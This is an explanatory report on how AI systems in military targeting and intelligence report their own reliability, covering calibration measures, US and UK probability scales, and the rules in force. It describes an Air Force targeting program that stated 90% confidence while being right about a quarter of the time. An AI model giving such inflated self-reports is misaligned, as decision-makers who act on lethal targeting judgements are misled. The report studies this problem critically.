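# Reliability reporting by AI systems in defence and national-security decisions

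## What does it mean for an AI system to report its own reliability?

An AI system reports its own reliability when it indicates how likely its answer is to be right. A program that labels a shape in drone video as a missile launcher may add "80%", and a language model that summarises intercepted messages may mark a name as doubtful. These indications are particularly important to armed forces and intelligence agencies because the people who act on the answers can seldom check them first-hand. In *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner cannot go and look at the enemy's missiles, so they rely on others to gather and interpret the information, and AI adds a further step to this delegation.

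An AI system has drawn a box around a vehicle on an officer's screen and labelled it "launcher". The officer can accept the label, reject it, or use an analyst's time or another drone pass to check it. The best choice depends on how likely the label is to be wrong, which the officer can't tell from the label alone.

### Where AI outputs reach decision-makers

The best-documented case is Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting and command software, whose main contractor is Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software handles a target. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, scan live satellite and drone feeds and mark potential targets on the user's screen with a yellow box. The user can select one, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike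 from the same display. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the models' labels. The explainer mentions the box and the label but no probability beside them, though the software may still have one.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of Maven users at over 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in the 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran. CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. Even with many people working in parallel, that leaves little time per target.

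Language models were added to the system later, and accounts of their role differ. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a recorded interview, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who has written a history of Maven, said that they speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in imagery. A commentary in War on the Rocks gives them a bigger role, saying that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Manson's account is probably safer to rely on because it is more specific and rests on her own reporting. (The Pentagon has since replaced Anthropic with OpenAI as Maven's supplier, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026).) There is less doubt about the models' effect. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson's figures that capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to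 5,000 once language models were added, and reports that the ability to cross-check the results has been eroding.

At the intelligence agencies, AI typically produces text. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. No human took part in the writing, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis also wants AI "coworkers" to draft key judgments and flag trends for analysts, but these are still only planned. The use of AI for triage is further along. Software at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can go straight to the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts,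 according to The Cipher Brief. The agency wants to expand this use of AI, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, quotes its cybersecurity chief on tasks that now take days or weeks. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024. That year, Hughes, Carter and colleagues' *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* addressed how to communicate trust and uncertainty in "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning intelligence that comes wholly or partly from machine learning.

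Caballero and Jenkins (2024) point out in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* that a model that only summarises can still have catastrophic effects in an armed conflict if senior commanders base decisions on a summary that contains an invented detail.

An Air Force experiment illustrates the officer's difficulty. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, and that some of the plans were wrong. The general who described the experiment concluded that humans would have to make sure all of them were viable. Checking every plan with equal care would lose much of the speed, but staff could keep a good deal of it if they knew which plans were likely to be bad.

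### The answer, the self-assessment and the outside test

*A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system's output into a prediction and a self-assessment of that prediction. An ordinary image classifier, for example, gives a picture a score for each category, and the scores add up to one. It might output 0.80 for launcher, 0.15 for lorry and 0.05 for bus. The prediction is the category with the largest score, "launcher", and the self-assessment is that score, 0.80. Once the software displays the self-assessment to a person or passes it to another program, it is also a self-report.

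A system can also assess its own reliability by outputting a range for a quantity, a set of categories that should contain the right one with a given probability, or a score for how far the input departs from its training data. Or it can abstain, and output "I don't know" instead of a category.

In the classifier just described, the answer and the self-assessment come out of one and the same computation. This is convenient, since the number costs nothing extra, but it is also a weakness: an unfamiliar image that pushes the network towards the wrong category can push the number up along with it. (Engineers have other ways to estimate reliability, some of which run a model many times over.)

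A self-assessment also applies to one particular claim, and anyone who reads a probability has to know which claim it refers to. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said afterwards that the three of them had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. On this account the detection was correct, since there was a vehicle. A detector could rightly have given "vehicle" a probability of 99%, but that figure would not have measured how likely it was that the people inside were fighters.

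Triage has a related gap. If the software scores only the intercepts it passes on, the analyst cannot tell from even perfect scores whether it filtered out an important message.

Test results are separate from both the system's answer and its self-assessment. Testers produce them by running the system on cases where the truth is already known and counting how often it is correct. The most recent public figures for Maven come from 2024 evaluations with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. War on the Rocks, which cites these figures, adds that the Pentagon has no independent benchmarking infrastructure to measure whether the gap has narrowed. The 60% figure describes Maven's performance, but Maven did not output it, and it would be the same if the software attached 99% confidence to every object it identified or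 gave no confidence number at all.

An AI system's reported confidence can be much higher than its measured accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) describes an experimental target-recognition program that did well when its sensor viewed the ground at an angle and had to find a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then used a different sensor to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, put the program's accuracy there at perhaps 25% and its confidence at 90%. He blamed the training data. Simpson gave these round figures in a talk, so they may not be precise, but they show why a system's self-report needs an independent check. An operator who saw only answers with 90% confidence would have needed to know where the missiles were to discover that most of those answers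 were wrong.

Intelligence agencies have not settled what they want from the reliability figures that AI systems report. The Cipher Brief lists, among the practical questions now facing CIA analysts, what level of confidence should accompany a machine-generated insight. The word "confidence" is itself awkward, because engineers use it for the probability that an answer is right, whereas intelligence analysts call that probability "likelihood" and use "analytic confidence" for how sound the basis of a judgement is.

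### Calibration and discrimination

A system's self-reports can be well calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. They are well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right at every confidence level. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. They discriminate well if right answers tend to come with higher probabilities than wrong ones.

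Suppose two systems each label 1,000 objects and get 700 right. System A reports 70% confidence in every label. System B reports 95% confidence in 500 labels, of which 475 are right, and 45% in the other 500, of which 225 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. An officer has time to check 500 labels by hand. With System A there is no reason to check one label over another, so the officer checks a random half, catches about 150 of the 300 errors and leaves about 150. With System B the officer checks the 500 labels at 45%, catches 275 errors and leaves 25. Although the systems have the same accuracy and calibration, about six times as many errors remain with System A.

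Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of calibration. The tester sorts the answers into bins by their stated probability. In each bin the tester takes the gap between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right, and then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|

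Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Systems A and B both have an ECE of zero, so the measure does not distinguish them. ECE also depends on where the tester sets the bin boundaries, because figures that are too high and figures that are too low can cancel out within a wide bin.

The Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a system that attaches 50% to everything scores 0.25 however often it is right. Suppose that answers with the stated probability p are in fact right with frequency q. Their average score is then

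q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right, (p − q)², is the penalty for bad calibration. It is zero when the stated figure equals the true frequency, so a system cannot expect to improve its score by stating a higher or lower figure. The second term, q(1 − q), is small when q is close to 0 or 1, which happens when the system separates the cases it nearly always gets right from those it nearly always gets wrong. For System A, the first term is zero and the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For System B, the two halves give 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, which average 0.1475. If the Air Force program had stated 90% confidence in every answer and been right a quarter of the time, it would have scored 0.61, far worse than if it had stated 50% for every answer.

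A further example, System C, separates its cases exactly as System B does but gives inflated figures, with 99% where System B has 95% and 85% where System B has 45%. To measure discrimination alone, testers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

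| | Stated probabilities | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70% on every case | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| System B | 95% on half, 45% on half | 70% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.1475 |
| System C | 99% on half, 85% on half | 70% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.228 |

System C has the worst Brier score in the table, and an officer who took its 85% at face value would trust those answers too much, because fewer than half of them are right. But System C would be just as useful as System B to an officer who only wanted to know which half of the answers to check. An engineer with test results could also easily turn System C into System B by replacing 99% with 95% and 85% with 45%. Relabelling can't do the same for System A, because it gives every case the same number.

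Canal and colleagues call ECE and the Brier score "generic" metrics because neither accounts for how the officer will use the number or how serious a mistake would be.

### Average accuracy and the case in hand

Maven's 60% is an average over the objects in the 2024 evaluations, but the officer wants to know how likely Maven is to be right about the one object boxed on the screen. The average is a fair estimate for that object only if it resembles the objects in the evaluations and the officer knows nothing that sets it apart from them.

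The first condition often fails in war. Manson told Bateman that when American staff in Europe set up a targeting cell at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and they had to gather new satellite images and have the algorithms retrained overnight. An accuracy figure from earlier tests would have been correct for the images in those tests, but it would not have measured how well the AI worked on images from Ukraine.

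Even when test conditions match the conditions of use, a system's average accuracy may not describe any of the cases it covers. System B is right 70% of the time overall, but it gets 95% of one half of its labels right and 45% of the other, so 70% is not the best available estimate for either half.

A self-report of 95% is also a frequency. The vehicle in the box either is a launcher or it isn't, but if the system is well calibrated, about 95 in every 100 answers with that figure are right. This lets the officer reason from a smaller group of cases that have more in common with the one on the screen, rather than from everything the system has ever labelled. But someone who has the right answers must count how many in that smaller group were correct to check that the frequency really is 95%, so a self-report needs an outside test before anyone can rely on it.

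A calibration test can also be too coarse for its purpose. Suppose a system attaches 70% confidence to every label, and is right 90% of the time over desert and 50% over snow. If testers try it on equal numbers of desert and snow images, they will find it perfectly calibrated. For a unit fighting in the snow, every 70% figure is 20 points too high. Calibration is always measured over a particular population of cases, so the unit's commander would have to ask the testers which population they used.

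## What do decision-makers need to know about how reliable a judgement is?

Ministers and commanders acted on judgements they could not check long before software produced any of them, and intelligence agencies have rules for telling them how far to trust each one. Most of these rules date from the years after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of mistaken intelligence about its weapons. The rules also apply to AI, at least indirectly, because its output usually reaches a minister in a report by a human analyst, who has to follow them.

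Under these rules, an analyst reports both how likely a judgement is to be true and how sound the basis for that estimate is.

### Likelihood

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for American analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), formally Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from a fixed list of terms, each of which stands for a range of percentages. The British equivalent is the Probability Yardstick, whose current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Both scales have seven bands.

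| ICD 203 terms | Range | Probability Yardstick terms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely, probable | about 55–75% |
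| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The American and British lists of probability terms are similar enough that an ally could misread them. An event with a probability of 42% is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. Adjacent American bands share endpoints, so an analyst could call an 80% event either "likely" or "very likely". The British bands have gaps between them and no term for exactly 50%. These overlaps and gaps probably matter little for human analysts, since few would insist on 78% rather than 80%. But a classifier's score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so someone has to decide which term to use for a score such as 0.78.

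Fixed terms also force the analyst to commit to a judgement. The UK government gives "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of what to avoid. "Might" is compatible with almost any probability, so nobody can show that the writer was wrong. ODNI likewise tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of error. An AI system's "I don't know" is useful to an officer who has other sources, but a system that abstained on every hard case would leave out the judgements its readers need most.

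### Analytic confidence

A probability estimate can be based on a lot of evidence or very little. Suppose two analysts each put the probability that a convoy is carrying missiles at 60%. The first has records of 1,000 similar convoys, 600 of which carried missiles, and the second has records of ten, six of which did. Inspectors then search ten more convoys and find no missiles. The first analyst's figure falls to 600 in 1,010, or 59%, and the second's falls to 6 in 20, or 30%. A commander who had heard only "60%" from each analyst would not have known that the second figure could change so much, or that it might be worth waiting for more information before acting on it.

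British analysts report this second property as an Analytical Confidence Rating, which can be high, moderate or low. In the UK government's definition it reflects how sound and stable the foundations of the likelihood are. Analysts choose the rating with an evaluation tool that has three criteria:

- Information base: the information and sources behind the assessment.
- Analytical rigour: how the analysts examined that information.
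- Complexity and volatility: how the subject itself affects the assessment, for example because the situation is changing quickly.

The rating comes with a short statement that explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how the analysts could become more confident. ICD 203 contains similar guidance for American analysts. They can base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. They should also name the causes of uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would make it more or less certain.

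The three British criteria can also be applied to a target classifier. Its information base is the set of images that engineers trained and tested it on, rigour depends on how they tested it, and volatility is the speed at which the enemy changes its camouflage or the seasons change the ground. The score on the officer's screen contains none of this. An 80% looks the same whether the classifier has been tested on 10,000 images of the same terrain or is being used on snow for the first time.

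### Why the two go in separate sentences

ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The directive's only explanation is "to avoid confusion". NIU (2024), a research paper from the US intelligence agencies' university, describes the rule's history. It was written in about 2019, and the government released it five years later.

After the Iraq failure, Congress required the agencies to evaluate whether their reports properly expressed uncertainty. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to give their level of confidence but did not define it, and each agency worked out its own criteria. Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow the results. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, responded with guidance to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements in the President's Daily Brief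 and the National Intelligence Council's products. The 2015 version of ICD 203 extended this practice to all the agencies.

If an analyst writes "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely", the reader can't tell whether "moderate" describes the chance of an attack or the quality of the sources. The reader may also lower their estimate of that chance because of a weakness that the analyst had already allowed for when choosing "likely". In NIU's invented example of the approved form, the analysts first state that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. In a second sentence, they state that they have moderate confidence in this judgement and give their reasons.

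Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences doesn't make them independent. NIU also considers a report that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, in which the analysts have low confidence, and calls it nonsensical. Analysts with poor evidence have no grounds to be 95% sure of anything. High confidence in a middling probability does make sense, since anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The same facts about the sources affect both measures, and NIU found that this overlap still confused both analysts and their readers. Agencies disagreed about the criteria for confidence levels, and most products seemed to get "moderate" by default. NIU put forward the option of replacing confidence levels altogether.

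The case of the two convoy analysts suggests that the agencies would lose something if they gave up the distinction. The distinction is real, even if the agencies have been bad at reporting it.

A likelihood may be of little use to a leader who doesn't know what it is based on. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes how analysts and officials debated in spring 2011 how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and the president said he found the discussion confusing, even misleading. The estimates could have differed because some people had better evidence than others, or because they all had the same evidence and weighed it differently, and a leader couldn't tell which from the figures alone. A commander whose software reports 95% while a human analyst says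 40% would have the same problem.

### Words or numbers

The bin Laden discussion was unusual in using percentages. *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that virtually all the intelligence organisations that adopted policies on probability after the Iraq failure chose standard lists of words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists phrases ("not very likely") as one option alongside precise values ("a 0.5 chance") and ranges ("between 0.3 and 0.6").

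The UK government expresses likelihood in words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could make them look more exact than they are. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief argues that nobody, human or language model, can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that even the existing bands make analysts draw overly fine distinctions. The same writer, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 scale. If that one person's recollection is typical, many readers see "likely" with no stated range. ICD 203 remains current, and ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's newest guidance on assessing an enemy's resolve still tells analysts to follow it.

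The best-known critic of this practice is David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency who chaired SAS-114, a NATO research group on communicating uncertainty in intelligence. One of his objections is that readers don't give the words their listed meanings. Wintle and colleagues had found in an experiment that the agencies' methods do a poor job of giving analysts and readers a shared meaning. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reanalyses their data with fairer measures of agreement, because the original was too harsh, and reaches the same conclusion. Dhami and Mandel accept that numbers have drawbacks too, since they are harder to get from analysts and some readers handle them badly. But they argue that training can reduce these problems, whereas words stay vague however well people are trained, and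 that agencies should reconsider their reliance on words.

There is also evidence that fine distinctions between probabilities carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them into coarser categories that match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. This counts against the practitioner's view that such distinctions are hair-splitting, at least for questions that can be settled by a fixed date, as tournament questions must be.

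The average loss from rounding need not be large, however. Suppose an analyst's private probabilities are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly over the American "likely" band, from 55% to 80%. The reader sees only the word and assumes the middle of the band, 67.5%. The first term of the Brier score, (p − q)², then averages the square of the band's width divided by 12:

0.25² / 12 ≈ 0.005

By comparison, System A's score was worse than System B's by 0.0625. Misreading a word can cost much more than rounding. If the analyst uses "unlikely" to mean 40% and the reader takes it to mean 10%, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, about 17 times as much. On these figures the strongest reason to print a number is that it stops the reader from guessing, and the extra precision is a smaller benefit. (It can still be decisive when the choice between two actions turns on whether the probability is above or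 below, say, 70%.)

Decision-makers can also misread a probability given as a number. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) cites an experiment that compared words with visual displays of probability in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between the words than between the displays, but they were inconsistent whichever format they used.

The argument about false precision is weaker for some AI outputs than for others. If a classifier reports 78%, and tests on thousands of images have shown that it is right in 78% of such cases, the precision is justified, and converting the figure to "likely" discards information. But a language model can also write "78%" beside a claim about a foreign leader's intentions, and nobody may ever have checked how often such claims turn out to be true. That figure deserves as much suspicion as a person's hunch stated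 to two digits. It is probably best to print the number with a range or a standard term, and to state whether any test supports it.

### How good are human judgements?

Holding AI systems to a standard that human analysts don't meet would be unfair, so it helps to know how well calibrated the analysts are. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), the main evidence, compared the probabilities in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts were very well calibrated and discriminated very well between events that happened and events that didn't. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions.

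Most of the remaining miscalibration was underconfidence. The analysts distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't well enough to justify more extreme probabilities than they gave. They were most cautious on the harder forecasts and on those that mattered most for policy. As with System C, the fix was mostly relabelling. Much of the underconfidence disappeared when Mandel and Barnes adjusted the figures.

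The Air Force's target-recognition program, unlike the analysts, was far too confident. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the analysts were forecasting political and military events and the program was finding missiles in images. An underconfident source is usually safer, though, because a reader who takes its figures literally will check too much rather than too little.

The Canadian result may not hold for other agencies, and most of them could not tell whether it does. *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science*, a review of research on forecasting, recommends that the intelligence community measure its forecasting accuracy regularly and with numbers. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that prominent insiders shaped the profession's standards without turning their ideas into testable hypotheses,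 and that some of today's best practices may be making analysis worse. Still, *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, a study that included Dutch military analysts, counts the work of Mandel and Barnes among several findings that analysts are better than their reputation.

When ministers ask for an AI system's track record, they are often asking for something they have never had for their human advisers. That is no reason to refuse, because a record is easier to compile for software, which can answer the same 1,000 test questions overnight, and because ministers know far less about how the software is likely to fail than about how their advisers are.

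### What senior British officials asked for

Hughes and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on what decision-makers want to know about AI in particular. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) carried out their study on commission from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the British government's leaders. Between June 2023 and January 2024 the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies talked through a simulated crisis about election security. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier. The classifier and its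 outputs were fictional but technically plausible.

The officials examined the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from open sources or secret intelligence that a person could follow. Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how engineers had trained and evaluated the model and where else people had used it. Several wanted a formal scheme to approve models. They also wanted expert briefings before the meeting, and saw a technical expert in the room as essential.

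The decision-makers had more confidence in the AI's ability to detect that something had happened than in its ability to work out why. They would have let its output start an investigation or direct the collection of more information, but they would not have taken high-stakes action on that output alone. Trusting detection more is reasonable, because testers can check a detector against known examples but often have no confirmed answer for the cause of an event.

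The officials' technical knowledge varied a lot. Those who knew most about AI led the discussion, and the others were left out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." More statistics would not have helped that person, and could have made things worse. Hughes and colleagues recall that Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson had struggled with scientific terms, statistics and graphs as prime minister.

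One proposal is to report in layers. The assessment itself should be clear to a reader with no technical background, and those who want more can request a technical annex on the system's performance and limits. One interviewee thought a report had failed if reading it took any skill. To prepare the assessment, the analyst first reduces several metrics, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, to two measures, which are how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been in the past. The analyst then combines these into a single "statistical confidence" rating, and uses it to help choose the Yardstick term and write the statement of analytic confidence. Of this process, the minister sees only the term and the statement.

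A minister could use such a rating, but it hides what kinds of error the system makes. Suppose a classifier scans 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are launchers. It marks 60 vehicles as launchers and is right about 40 of them, so it makes 20 false alarms and misses 10 launchers. Its accuracy is 97%. Its precision, the share of marked vehicles that really are launchers, is only 67%, and its recall, the share of real launchers that it finds, is 80%. An officer about to order a strike needs the precision, because one marked vehicle in three is something else. A commander who wants to send troops down the road needs to know that the classifier misses one launcher in five. Neither could work out the figure they need from a single rating, and the 97% would reassure them both. Hughes and colleagues do expect analysts to see precision and recall, so the analyst would have to know which decision the report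 was for.

Using one rating for both likelihood and confidence also brings back the overlap that NIU complained about. If an analyst lowers "highly likely" to "likely" because the classifier is unreliable, and then lowers the confidence rating for the same reason, the minister may discount the judgement twice.

Participants were more relaxed about disclosure. Most thought a final report need only mention that AI had played a part, since the analyst remains responsible for the judgement and has already taken the software's limits into account. If AI had a minor role, such as helping to corroborate a source, even this mention might be clutter, and one interviewee warned that details about a tool could lead readers to give it too much weight. But a whole assessment can also depend on an AI output and be unsound if that output is wrong. Hughes and colleagues therefore asked for guidance on the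 threshold for disclosure.

This evidence comes from a small study of sixteen people discussing one fictional scenario, so it can't show how common their attitudes are in government. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. They describe no parallel group that received the same intelligence without any mention of AI, so the finding of extra scrutiny rests on a comparison with normal practice rather than on a controlled test. The study covers only strategic decisions, leaving out operational and tactical ones such as the officer's decision about a boxed vehicle. It also excludes intelligence from allies and deliberate attacks on the AI. Officials may also ask for information that reassures them without improving their decisions, and experiments are needed to test this. Hughes and colleagues expect decision-makers to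 want less assurance as AI becomes more familiar, which would be fine if the systems have proved reliable, but people can also get used to unreliable ones.

Even less is known about what analysts want. In 2025 Dreslin and Baweja, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, designed a study to find out. They planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories about how they deal with uncertainty in their work, then show them outputs from large AI models with the uncertainty presented in different ways. They had not yet done any interviews when they published the design, so it offers only hypotheses. One is that analysts and AI researchers may mean different things by "uncertainty", which seems likely given the trouble that "confidence" has caused.

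In their first recommendation, Hughes and colleagues asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts, for guidance on how to communicate uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, with standard terms for its limitations. The UK government's explanation of the Yardstick and the confidence ratings, published in March 2025, 11 months after the study, does not mention AI. PHIA does not appear to have published separate guidance on the subject since, although it may have issued some inside government.

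### Seven things a decision-maker needs to know

The rules for human analysts and the requests of the British officials suggest seven things that a decision-maker needs to know about a judgement that depends on AI. The list combines these sources and does not appear in this form in either government's rules or in the CETaS study.

1. How likely this particular judgement is to be true. The figure, or a word with a fixed range, has to refer to a specific claim, so a language model's summary needs one for each important claim it contains. Designers still need visual conventions for showing them, according to *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025).

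2. How sound the basis for that likelihood is. This means the quality and quantity of the evidence, including the data behind the model, and how much the figure could move if more came in. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require analysts to reference their products fully so that others can audit them, and a summary whose claims nobody can trace to a source would fall short of that.

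3. How often the system makes each type of error under the conditions of use. False alarms and misses harm different people, and overall accuracy can hide either. The rates have to come from conditions like the ones the unit is facing.

4. Whether this case lies within the conditions that testers have covered. Human analysts have no exact equivalent to report, though the British criterion of complexity and volatility comes close. An analyst who has never seen a certain kind of vehicle will usually know it and can say so, whereas a classifier that has to choose between "launcher", "lorry" and "bus" will put even a fishing boat into one of the three.

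5. What causes the doubt, and what would change the judgement. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* had conflicting information about an approaching aircraft. As Dreslin and Baweja recount, officers reported that it was descending towards the ship to attack, while its transponder signal indicated a commercial flight. The crew shot it down and killed all 290 people aboard an Iranian airliner. A probability of 70% that the aircraft was hostile would not have told the captain that two sources contradicted each other, or which one to check again. It also matters whether the doubt comes from randomness that no further information can remove or from gaps in knowledge that another drone pass could fill, because only the second kind is worth waiting to resolve.

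6. Whether AI contributed to the judgement, at least if the judgement would fall without it. (Intelligence Community Directive 505 deals with AI in the American agencies.) Disclosure also protects the corroboration that the British officials wanted. Two reports that agree are weaker support for each other if both depend on the same model, since one mistake could have produced both, and a reader who doesn't know that AI was involved can't ask.

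7. Whether someone independent has checked the system and the way its results are reported. Hughes and colleagues propose a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, with each organisation then approving a system's use for a specific problem. One checker may not be enough. In *Better Together*, 15 trained raters used criteria based on ICD 203 to score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters' scores were unreliable, while averages over groups were good to excellent, and the recommendation was to use at least three raters. This is also the one item on the list that an AI system cannot supply about itself, however good its self-assessment becomes.

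## What do current rules require to be tested and reported?

American and British rules call for a lot of testing of AI systems, but the results mostly go to the officials who supervise the systems. An officer or minister who reads a system's output must usually be told that AI was involved, but little else.

Four sets of rules matter most. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), governs AI in the American intelligence agencies. It implements part of a statute, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (50 U.S.C. 3334m). Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies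 to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What has to accompany an individual output |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 505 | Each agency reports waivers and disruptive changes to the intelligence community's chief AI officer | A notice that AI produced or substantially influenced the data, unless security or operations prevent it |
| 50 U.S.C. 3334m | Suppliers give documentation to the agencies, whose heads track performance | Nothing |
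| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon's sponsor submits evidence to senior Pentagon officials | Nothing, though the operator must be able to see the system's status |
| JSP 936 | The boards of the main defence organisations give a yearly assurance statement to the ministry's second most senior civil servant | A statement that AI played a part |

### What is in force in late 2026

The American rules differ in legal authority, which affects how long they last. Only Congress can change a statute, but a president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum without Congress.

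In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a framework for managing AI risk. The framework required agencies to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions. It also barred them from circulating intelligence analysis produced solely by AI unless they warned readers of its source. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes its main purpose as faster adoption. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

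NSPM-11's section on assurance requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These requirements apply to the system as a whole, so a system could meet all four and still not show an officer which of its answers to doubt.

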